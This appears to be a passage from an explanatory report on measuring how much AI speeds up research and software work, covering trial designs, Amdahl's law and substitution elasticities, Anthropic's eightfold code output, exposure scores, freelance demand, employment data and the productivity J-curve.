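| Shorter trials with higher pay | Refusals and withheld tasks | Evidence on longer projects; money |
| Allowing or forbidding AI for each developer, not each task | Withheld tasks | Precision; refusals probably increase |
| Giving everyone the same task | Withheld tasks | Developers' own work and their knowledge of it |
| Staggered roll-outs | Recruitment and refusals | The researchers' control over who gets AI and when |
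| Records of use and output | Cost and small samples | A reliable comparison with work done without AI |

Allowing or forbidding AI for all of a developer's work gives less precise results than having each developer work under both conditions, which largely cancels out the big differences between developers. If each works under only one condition, having a few fast developers in the same group can look like an effect of AI. The ban also covers all of a participant's work instead of about half, so the heaviest AI users have even more reason to refuse to take part.

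Any trial design that includes a group working without AI becomes more expensive as AI improves. If both groups do the same number of similar tasks and the uplift is 3, the group without AI accounts for three quarters of the paid hours.

Using records avoids that expense, but researchers still have to work out who used AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), which examines Microsoft's introduction of two such agents, warns that inferring AI use from indirect signs produces errors in both directions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* instead uses the tools' logs to date each developer's adoption, then compares the same developer over time. This removes fixed differences between developers, but it doesn't randomise when they adopt AI. A developer who starts using an agent at the beginning of a suitable project will therefore seem to gain more from it than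 others would.

Epoch AI examined the output of 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of their working days rated at 12 hours or more on Epoch's scale of effort rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch thinks this suggests uplift but isn't causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken an engineer without AI.

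METR's latest trial has no AI-free group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

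Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, and nobody could withhold a task. Counting only active time also avoids the problem of how to count the hours an agent works alone. The delay was short by the standards of field trials, although Epoch AI was already testing Fable 5.2 by then. However, the pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure uplift over no AI. It also uses a single task with a result that a computer can time, and AI has improved fastest on that kind of work.

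A series of such comparisons could still track growth in uplift. If the next model gave a speedup of 1.5 over Fable 5 on similar work, its speedup over Opus 4.6 would be about 2.7. The errors would multiply along with the speedups, and METR would need to replace the task once people using AI had little left to improve. To convert these relative speedups into an absolute uplift, METR would still need at least one group willing to do the work without AI.

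## From hours saved to the share of tasks automated

Even a trial with a control group working without AI measures only how long people took, and timeline models need a different input. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) starts from the share of AI research that AI has automated, while the AI Futures Project forecasts how much AI speeds up AI progress as a whole. To use a trial, a forecaster has to convert hours into one of these quantities. The result varies with how the parts of a job depend on each other, which trials rarely test.

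### Amdahl's law

The usual conversion comes from computer engineering, where Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole program when only part of it runs faster. Suppose a job takes one unit of time without AI. AI affects a fraction $f$ of that time and makes the affected work $s$ times as fast. The rest of the job still takes $1-f$, and the affected work now takes $f/s$, so the uplift is

$$U = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

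Solving for the share gives

$$f = \frac{1 - 1/U}{1 - 1/s}.$$

If AI does the affected work instantly, $s$ is infinite and $f$ equals the proportion of time saved. With a finite $s$, the same uplift requires a larger $f$.

| Uplift | Share if $s$ is unlimited | $s = 10$ | $s = 5$ | $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 19% | 21% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 83% | 94% | Impossible |
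| 20 | 95% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

An uplift of 2 could mean that AI has fully automated half the job, or that it doubles people's speed on everything. If it has automated half, further progress requires AI to learn tasks it can't yet do. If it helps with everything, progress could come from people spending less time on instructions and checks. Readers can't tell which case applies from a trial that reports only the overall uplift.

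By contrast, METR's November pilot measured a speed-up on a single task, but not how much of a researcher's job consists of such tasks.

Checking also limits $s$, which was at most 3.6 in OpenAI's GDPval study. With $s$ at 3.6, an uplift of 2 requires AI to help with 69% of the job, and an uplift of 20 is impossible even if AI helps with all of it. Daniel Kokotajlo associates an uplift of 20 with an Automated Coder in the simple model that Lifland and colleagues published in August. Reaching that uplift would require AI to take over most of the checking as well.

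Their full model puts the threshold at an uplift of 32. With unlimited $s$, uplifts of 20 and 32 correspond to shares of 95% and 97%, so a forecaster who extrapolates the share would have to know it very precisely. This is one reason to extrapolate uplift instead. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate $U - 1$, which equals $f/(1-f)$ when $s$ is unlimited. If that ratio grows exponentially, the share follows an S-curve much like the one METR's February model assumes.

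### Where the conversion fails

METR's first trial measured an uplift of 0.84, meaning that AI slowed people down. With unlimited $s$, the formula turns this into an automated share of −19%. That result is meaningless because unlimited $s$ implies that AI does its part of the work instantly.

AI can speed up some tasks even when it slows work down on average. If AI halved the time for a fifth of the work and made the rest take 36% longer, the total time would still rise by 19%. That fifth is what matters for forecasting automation, but the average conceals it.

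Even when the implied share is positive, its size depends on the study. If $s$ is unlimited, the result for returning developers in METR's second trial implies a share of 18%, while the median speed uplift of 3 in METR's 2026 survey implies 67%. METR's model assumes a share of 25% to 50% for January 2026, equivalent to an uplift of 1.33 to 2, but METR describes the model's inputs as educated guesses.

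A subtler failure arises because people reallocate their time. In Amdahl's law, $f$ is a share of the work people did before they had AI. METR's engineer spends half the day on code changes, and making those changes five times as fast gave an uplift of 3 on new tasks. A forecaster who put that 3 into the formula, with $s = 5$, would conclude that AI affects 83% of the job, when the correct figure is 50%. If code changes were 20 times as fast, the same mistake would give 95%.

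The wording of a survey can reduce this problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the staff who reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview were estimating its effect on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. Their estimates are closer to measuring uplift on old tasks than METR had guessed.

However, it makes the answer harder to explain by coding alone. If coding had taken half their time, instant coding would have at most doubled their output. A fourfold uplift on the same mix of tasks requires AI to affect at least 75% of the old work. Either AI was already helping a lot with work other than coding, or the respondents were overestimating the uplift. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower.

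New tasks of low value can inflate the share further. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If one engineer spent all of April on it, comparing the times would give an uplift of 48 and an automated share of 98%. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had long put off such work, so it probably didn't value them at four years of an engineer's salary.

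The proportion of code that AI writes is an even worse substitute for $f$. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. But its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before, so the remaining 20% could be up to 1.6 times their entire previous output. The 80% figure also excludes the time people spend directing and reviewing the AI.

### When tasks can partly replace one another

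Amdahl's law also assumes that a job always needs the same tasks in the same proportions. Economists call such tasks strict complements, meaning that extra work on one is useless without more work on the others. If half of research time goes to coding and AI makes coding instant, the other half still takes as long as before, so the uplift can't exceed 2.

Research is probably more flexible than that. A researcher who can get code almost for free might run ten quick experiments instead of spending a day working out which one is most promising. The extra code then replaces some of the thinking. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. It is 0 for strict complements and rises as the tasks become more interchangeable. In the notation used above, with $f$ still the share of time before AI, the general formula is

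$$U = \left[f\,s^{\sigma-1} + (1-f)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

This assumes that people divide their time in the most productive way. Setting $\sigma = 0$ gives Amdahl's law. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the formula becomes $U = s^f$, the result for a Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists often use as a default.

The conversion changes if tasks can replace one another even slightly. The AI Futures Project's main model allows a small degree of substitution between coding tasks, equivalent to $\sigma = 1/3$. The table shows the share of tasks automated that would produce each uplift if AI did those tasks instantly.

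| Uplift | $\sigma = 0$ (strict complements) | $\sigma = 1/3$ | $\sigma = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 11% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% | 29% |
| 20 | 95% | 86% | 78% |

Greater flexibility therefore means that a given measured uplift is evidence of less automation, and that AI can reach a given uplift, such as the one required for an Automated Coder, while people still do more of the work. For a forecast that starts from measured uplift, the first effect increases the amount of further automation needed and the second reduces it. Going from an uplift of 2 to 20 means raising the automated share by 45 percentage points at $\sigma = 0$, from 50% to 95%, and by 49 points at $\sigma = 1/2$.

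The assumption also matters for forecasts about the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti model the automation of both goods and ideas, and find that economic growth accelerates remarkably slowly because of "weak links", tasks that other tasks can't easily replace. By contrast, an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), which METR discusses, assumes an elasticity of 1. They found that people regularly used the Claude chatbot for tasks accounting for 11% of wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, from which they estimated a productivity gain of about 17%. Amdahl's law gives 10% from the same two numbers.

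Another reason METR thinks 17% is too high is that the estimate takes the 80% time saving from particular requests to Claude and applies it to a whole group of related tasks. AI can make translating one paragraph five times as fast without speeding up all of a translator's work that much. Within each group, people may have shifted toward the tasks Claude does best. If they shifted enough, a huge speed-up on those requests could come with almost no gain in value.

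### Eight times as much code

The eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic is a good test of these formulas. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa asks how much more research an engineer or researcher gets done with such a rise. Kwa assumes that coding took half of research time before AI, that AI doesn't speed up anything else, that new code is as useful per line as old code, and that people divide their time sensibly.

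Under Cobb-Douglas, people still spend half their time on code, so if they produce eight times as much code, they must be coding eight times as fast. The uplift is $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

If coding and the rest of research are strict complements, the uplift can't exceed 2. Useful code can't more than double either, because the rest of the research couldn't use any more, so an eightfold rise in useful code is impossible. Either code can partly replace other work, or Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code they don't need.

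Kwa takes the first view and calculates the uplift for a range of elasticities.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Speed-up on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other work. When code is a poor replacement, people move their time out of coding, so only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times the code, and that speed-up frees many hours for other work. When code is a good replacement, people spend most of their time on it, so a smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa considers the top row implausible because it has researchers coding for less than 4% of their time. Data on how Anthropic's staff divide their days would narrow the range further.

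These figures also show how badly Amdahl's law can mislead. With unlimited $s$, the law implies from an uplift of 2.83 that AI has automated 65% of the work. But in Kwa's calculation, AI affects only coding, which is half of the work, and under Cobb-Douglas people still spend as much time on coding as before.

The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent on coding. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. At 30%, the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls to 1.9, and at 60% it rises to 3.5. The uplift therefore exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of the time.

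Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI (range 1.22 to 2.57). If that ratio applied to Anthropic, the real increase in code would be 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2.1.

AI may also help more with unimportant code than with code where mistakes are costly. When Kwa allows for this, the estimate falls from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. Adding the correction for wordiness lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

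Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the rise. In late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, output per person was 2.5 times its old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second, although the newer models didn't seem much wordier. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address working code that nobody much needs. Kwa has seen plenty of such code at METR, such as a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project.

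If people use their time well, such code must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code when AI lets them write it 25 times as fast. Otherwise, they would do better to write ordinary code by hand. But that minimum is very low, and people may write code with AI partly because it is fun.

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's field trials, is one of the colleagues who disagree with Kwa. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Those adjustments would leave a roughly 2.5-fold increase and an uplift of 1.6. Rush also questions the figure because it is an average over everyone who contributed code. If the largest gains were in jobs outside research, they would be weak evidence about the speed of research.

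Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. The uplift could be higher because AI presumably helps with some work besides code, and a speed-up of 1.3 on that work would raise the Cobb-Douglas figure from 2.8 to 3.2. The code data make an uplift near 1 hard to believe, but they don't show whether it is above or below 2. Determining that would require measuring how much of the new code is useful, which Anthropic could do with its own records.

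### Faster workers, extra workers and faster progress

A forecaster with a good estimate of uplift still has to decide what to compare it with. In the Redwood Research post on Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes between speeding up a company's staff, which is what uplift has meant so far, and adding staff. Greenblatt considers having four times as many people, with the same skills and knowledge of the company, much less valuable than having the same people work four times as fast. Some work has to happen in sequence, and larger teams spend more time coordinating.

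In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares a tenfold uplift to giving researchers ten days for every day that passes outside. A team of ten can't match that, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have had the same effect at Anthropic.

Suppose a company's speed grows with the square root of its staff. An uplift of 2 would then be equivalent to having four times the staff, and an uplift of 10 to having a hundred times. METR asked people in a survey how many copies of themselves their teams would need. Their answers are estimates of extra workers, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as uplifts.

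The same confusion can lead to a wrong input in a model. METR's February model multiplies the number of workers by $1/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of tasks automated, so automating half the tasks is like doubling the staff. Because the model assumes diminishing returns, doubling the staff raises research output by only 7% to 27%. Entering a field trial's uplift of 2 as a share of 50% would therefore understate its effect, because the trial measured how much faster individuals became. Under the square-root rule, the correct input would be four times the staff, or a share of 75%.

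The pace of AI progress is different again, because progress also depends on computing power. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and companies need it to train larger models. Greenblatt treats the speed of research on better algorithms as proportional to

$$(\text{worker uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power for experiments})^{0.45}.$$

Greenblatt then assumes that such research produces two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs produce the rest. If computing power stays on its usual path, an uplift of 4 would make the research 2.15 times as fast. Overall progress would be 1.75 times as fast, since the third that comes from larger training runs wouldn't speed up.

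This is why a 1.7-fold pace is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. The 1.7 is the part of the speed-up due to AI, which Lifland and colleagues derived in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table applies Greenblatt's method to this figure. The first and last rows use weights that Greenblatt considers less likely but somewhat plausible.

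| Weight on labour | Pace if staff are 1.7 times as productive | Worker uplift needed for a 1.7-fold pace | Worker uplift needed for a doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.30 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.23 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.12 | 11 | 21 |

With the middle weight, staff who are 1.7 times as productive raise the pace by less than a quarter. Raising the pace to 1.7 times its original level requires staff who are 3.7 times as productive. If speed grows with the square root of staff, that productivity gain is equivalent to having almost 14 times as many people.

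Kwa calculates that an uplift of 2.8 would make research 1.8 times as fast, and that doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5. Kwa compares these figures with Anthropic's threshold, but that threshold concerns a doubling of overall progress, not research speed. Once training runs are included, the speedup falls from 1.8 to 1.5 and the required uplift rises from 3.5 to 5.3.

Cotra's estimate is higher still. Weighting labour and computing power equally, Cotra finds that doubling the pace of progress initially requires an uplift of roughly 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the required uplift may be around 10 after several months, although this is very uncertain.

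All these conversions assume that computing power for experiments grew no faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would have strong reasons to give them more computing power too. In Greenblatt's formula, if researchers' speed and computing power grow by the same factor, research speeds up by that factor. A doubled pace would then need an uplift of only 2.5, less than half the 5.3 in the table. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration would be below 50%, while METR had put it at about 80%.

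In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasons that if extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace, scarce computing power can't be as strict a limit as some economists believe, though it could still become one later. That inference is only as strong as the evidence that labour caused the speed-up. If Anthropic expanded labour and computing power together, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what more labour could achieve alone.

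## Work that AI could do versus work that it does

Outside AI companies, AI may be able to do a task for years before many people use it for that task. Economists therefore distinguish between actual use and exposure, an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Exposure is much larger than use, and what this gap implies for a timeline forecast depends on why people don't use AI for more of those tasks.

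### How exposure scores are made

The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses O\*NET, a US database that splits 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, such as emailing customers to confirm their orders. Human raters and GPT-4 separately judged whether AI could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could save that much time, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with core tasks counting double.

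On these scores, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% figure depends heavily on the extra software, much of which did not yet exist. Human raters put only 3% of workers in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49% if developers built every tool the raters could foresee.

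For language models used alone, human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks, but they would have agreed on 75% by chance because both rated only about 15% of tasks as exposed. Their agreement was much better when they took possible software into account. The human raters also knew AI better than they knew the occupations, and they worked from one-line descriptions.

### Why exposure carries no date

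Eloundou and colleagues said they were not predicting when anyone would develop or adopt the software. Their scores describe only early 2023, when the raters had GPT-3.5-generation models in mind. To get a date, a forecaster would need at least two sets of ratings made under the same rules at different times, plus a threshold that corresponds to the milestone.

The scores also count a task the same whether AI makes a person twice as fast or does all the work, so they can't measure progress beyond a halving of the time. Raters judged that, on average, 14% of an occupation's tasks were exposed to a language model alone and 46% were exposed with extra software. If AI exactly halved the time for those tasks, and every task took equally long, Amdahl's law would give an uplift of only 1.08 in the first case and 1.30 in the second. High exposure can therefore mean a fairly small effect even if everyone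 uses AI wherever it helps.

Older exposure studies show the risk of reading the scores as forecasts. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk of automation, according to a review by Epoch AI. Arntz and colleagues rated individual tasks instead of whole occupations and put the share at high risk at 9% across the OECD countries. The review found remarkably little agreement between methods, and only expert surveys gave explicit dates.

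### From exposed tasks to profitable ones

An employer has little reason to automate a task if the AI system costs more than the worker's time. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu added this condition to the exposure estimates. He took about 20% of US work tasks to be exposed to AI. To estimate the share of those worth automating, he used an MIT study of computer vision, which Manning, in *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, calls a pioneering attempt to go beyond exposure. The MIT study found that automation would be cost-effective for about 23% of the exposed vision work. Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6% of all tasks.

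Early experiments on writing and customer support suggested that AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by an average of 27%. Labour makes up slightly more than half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. The gain in productivity is then

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066,$$

or 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

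All three inputs come from early systems. The exposure ratings date from 2023, and the experiments used chatbots that were much weaker than current models. The 23% figure is for vision systems, not language models. It depends on what a firm would pay to develop a vision system for its own tasks, whereas one language model can serve many firms and tasks with little extra development.

The table shows how the result changes with each input. The new exposure figure is the share of tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' human raters considered exposed once software was included. The new labour saving is the time saving implied by GPT-5.5's score on OpenAI's GDPval tasks. The 50% for profitable tasks is an assumption, used to show how much the result depends on that input.

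| Input | Acemoglu's value | New value | Ten-year productivity gain if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 47% | 1.6% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 57% | 1.4% |
| All three together | | | 7.2% |

No single change has a dramatic effect, but the inputs multiply, so the three together raise the gain about elevenfold. The last row isn't a forecast, because the GDPval tasks suit AI unusually well and the calculation ignores new kinds of work and any acceleration of research. It does show that the 0.66% estimate reflects AI of about 2023 and is a poor guide to what AI in 2026 could add.

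### What people use AI for

Usage records show what people have done with AI rather than what a rater guesses it could do. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings with records of how people use Claude into a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts as covered if raters judged that AI could speed it up and work-related use of Claude for it passes a minimum level. Use that automates the task gets full weight, and use in which a person works with Claude gets half. The researchers then average across each job's tasks, weighting each task by the time people spend on it.

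Computing and mathematical occupations have a theoretical exposure of 94% but an observed exposure of 33%. Observed exposure is highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and is 67% for data entry workers. It is zero for about 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards.

Unused ability accounts for only part of the gap between 94% and 33%. If all the use in computing jobs had been collaborative, 33% would mean that people used Claude for tasks that take up 66% of working time. The records also exclude the use of rival products. The theoretical figure includes tasks that AI can only speed up, so some of the gap is work that AI couldn't have automated.

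Other features make observed exposure too high. A task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most workers still do it by hand. Those users may not work in the occupation that the task belongs to. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from US ChatGPT users and found that 43.5% of occupation-specific messages concerned an occupation other than the user's. A salesperson who explores customer data with AI adds to the recorded use for analysts' tasks. Such use could reduce demand for analysts even if no analyst adopts AI.

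Observed exposure is at least somewhat informative about jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034 for every additional ten percentage points of coverage. Anthropic found no such relationship with the 2023 ratings alone. This mildly supports preferring usage data, although it compares the measure with another forecast rather than with actual employment growth.

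### Demand for freelancers

AI's effects may appear early in freelance work, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* presented a study with Upwork that found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed budgets for AI-related postings were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same subcategory and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly AI-related contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

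Working 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would raise a project's cost by 43%. This comparison is rough because the prices and hours come from different sets of contracts, but it suggests that the budgets are larger mostly because the projects involve more work. The study can't show that AI made the projects bigger, since clients with big projects may be more likely to ask for AI. It also compares postings that mention AI with those that don't, so it excludes jobs that clients never posted because a chatbot did them.

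Studies of total demand find a decline. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while price became more useful. An earlier study, described in The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, found that postings for work prone to automation fell 21% relative to postings for manual work after ChatGPT's release. The studies measured different things, so the difference between 7% and 21% doesn't mean that the effect shrank.

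Raw counts of postings look worse. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites figures from the data firm Vollna showing that postings fell 32% in writing, 27% in IT and 20% in translation in 2025. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings on Upwork fell 29.3%. But the whole market fell 19.1%, so entry-level postings fell about 13% relative to the market. A general decline in the platform's business could account for the rest of the fall.

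According to the same article, Upwork's managers reported a clear effect of AI on contracts of $500 or less. That matches the launch results of the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. In this market, demand seems to have weakened first for the kind of work AI had become able to finish.

### Employment and hiring

Heavy use of AI in an occupation does not necessarily reduce employment in it. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons, including that some customers want to deal with a person and that lower prices can attract more business. Employment data are therefore a less direct test of AI's abilities than freelance contracts.

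Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of US workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30% who had no exposure. The difference hardly changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers estimate that they could have detected a change in this difference of about one percentage point. They would easily have seen a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%, but not the loss of a few jobs in a thousand.

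In a 2025 study, Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab also found little effect, with no unusual changes in the mix of US occupations.

Unemployment figures can miss people who were never hired, because a student who can't find a first job may stay in education or take a job in another field. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in ADP payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, mainly because of slower hiring. Anthropic found something similar in a government survey: the rate at which people of that age started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, and older workers showed no such fall. TechInformed notes that a chart of job starts in Anthropic's paper had the labels of the two groups reversed until 8 March, so early copies are confusing on this point.

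Slower hiring also explains the largest published job losses. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 path (about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

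The 700,000 is a count of jobs, but the 1.5 million shortfall depends on the trend line. The whole shortfall disappears if white-collar employment would have grown about two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 anyway. The choice of industries matters as much. Levanon's earlier *Three Million Missing Jobs* estimated a shortfall twice as large for finance, information, and professional and business services. Both figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, where Levanon is chief economist.

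The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for the whole decline. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so something else must have stopped the growth. The Burning Glass researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. AI could still have deepened the decline later, and the industries' output continued to grow as their employment fell. Employers may also have hired less because they expected AI to improve. The missing jobs would then reflect employers' forecasts as well as what AI could do at the time.

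Polls of workers give incomplete evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll in which about 3% of respondents had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% had moved into a role that AI created. But all 1,250 respondents were employed, so the poll left out people who had lost a job and not found another, and young people still looking for their first.

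### Reasons for the gap

Anthropic gives the example of authorising repeat prescriptions and passing the details to a pharmacy. Raters judged that a language model could halve the time this takes, and the Anthropic researchers think the rating is right, but they have never observed Claude doing it. The usage records would look the same whether the law requires a person to authorise the prescription, the AI lacks access to the pharmacy's software, doctors have never thought of using it, or it makes a dangerous mistake once in a hundred prescriptions.

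Other data could separate the explanations.

| Reason for low use | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Missing capability | AI fails the task in tests, even with a large budget and full access to the necessary files and software |
| Unreliability | AI succeeds on some attempts and fails on others; people use it only when checking is quick |
| Cost | Use rises when prices fall, with no change in the model |
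| Law | Use differs between places or professions that have different rules for the same task |
| Habit | Use differs between similar workers with the same tools, and grows even when the tools stay the same |

The tests in the first two rows need people who know the work. Mertens and colleagues' ratings of AI's success on work tasks are one source of such evidence. For the other tests, researchers need records of AI use that they can match with prices, rules and dates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) released data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which could help researchers study the effect of legal differences, though countries also differ in income and language. Manning suggests studying staged releases, in which some firms get a new AI system before others. If firms with early access quickly started using AI for a task they had left to people, missing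 capability or unreliability would be the more likely explanation for the earlier gap. If use rose slowly and kept rising between releases, that would suggest habit or the time firms need to reorganise.

Low use of AI counts against a benchmark-based forecast of AI capability only if missing capability is the cause. If doctors avoid AI because of the law, that is no reason to expect AI that can handle prescriptions to arrive later. Cost, law and habit can still delay the economic effects by years, so forecasts of employment or growth have to allow for them. Unreliability matters to both capability and economic forecasts when the milestone requires AI to work without supervision, because an AI that needs constant checking has not reached it.

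There is little evidence on the mix of reasons, but the mix differs between kinds of work. Epoch AI began to automate its basic charts once a model could usually produce an acceptable one, and Upwork lost small contracts of the kind that agents could complete. In both cases, use followed ability fairly closely, and a client or manager could hand over the work without asking a regulator or redesigning a department. Engineers at a leading AI company are in a similar position, with early access to new models and few legal limits on how they write code. The tasks they still do themselves are therefore better evidence of what AI can't yet do than low use of AI in a hospital or a bank.

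## Why economic statistics may lag behind AI capability

A hospital or bank that adopts AI may look less productive for a while because its staff spend time learning the tools and redesigning their work, and national accounts count little of that effort as output. Economists who expect large effects from AI often cite this to explain why official figures show so little so far. The explanation is sound as accounting, but it applies to only some of the weak real-world evidence. Its supporters can also use it to explain away any disappointing figure unless they say how large the uncounted effort is and when it should raise measured productivity.

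### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that this is normal for a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy can use, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Besides buying the technology, a firm that wants to take orders online has to write software, retrain its staff and teach its customers to use the new system. Economists call spending on this work intangible investment. The firm makes fewer goods while people do the work, and although they create valuable skills and processes, the accounts mostly record only the lost output.

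Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. Later, the new skills and processes help produce goods that the accounts count. Because nobody recorded the earlier investment, the extra goods look like a pure gain in productivity, and the measured figure becomes too high. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

For growth rates, the error is

$$g_{\text{measured}} - g_{\text{true}} = \frac{rK}{Y}\,g_K - \frac{zI}{Y}\,g_I.$$

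$Y$ is measured output, $K$ is the stock of uncounted capital, and $r$ is what each unit of that capital earns in a year. $I$ is the year's uncounted investment, $z$ is its cost per unit, and each $g$ is a growth rate. The first term is growth from uncounted capital, which statisticians mistake for higher productivity. The second is growth in output that they miss.

Suppose a firm makes 100 units a year. In year 1 it diverts 5 units' worth of labour and equipment to retraining, and makes 95. Statisticians record a 5% fall in productivity, because inputs are unchanged and they do not count the training as output. If the training earns 10% a year, the firm makes 100.5 units a year from year 2 onwards. At a discount rate of 10%, the extra half unit a year forever is worth exactly the 5 units the firm gave up, so its true output in year 1 was still 100. Measured productivity rises by 5.8% in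 year 2, although the firm is no better than before at turning its inputs, including the training, into output.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the firm diverts 5 units every year and the training never goes out of date.

| Year | Measured output, one year of retraining | Measured output, retraining every year |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 95.5 |
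| 6 | 100.5 | 97.5 |
| 11 | 100.5 | 100 |

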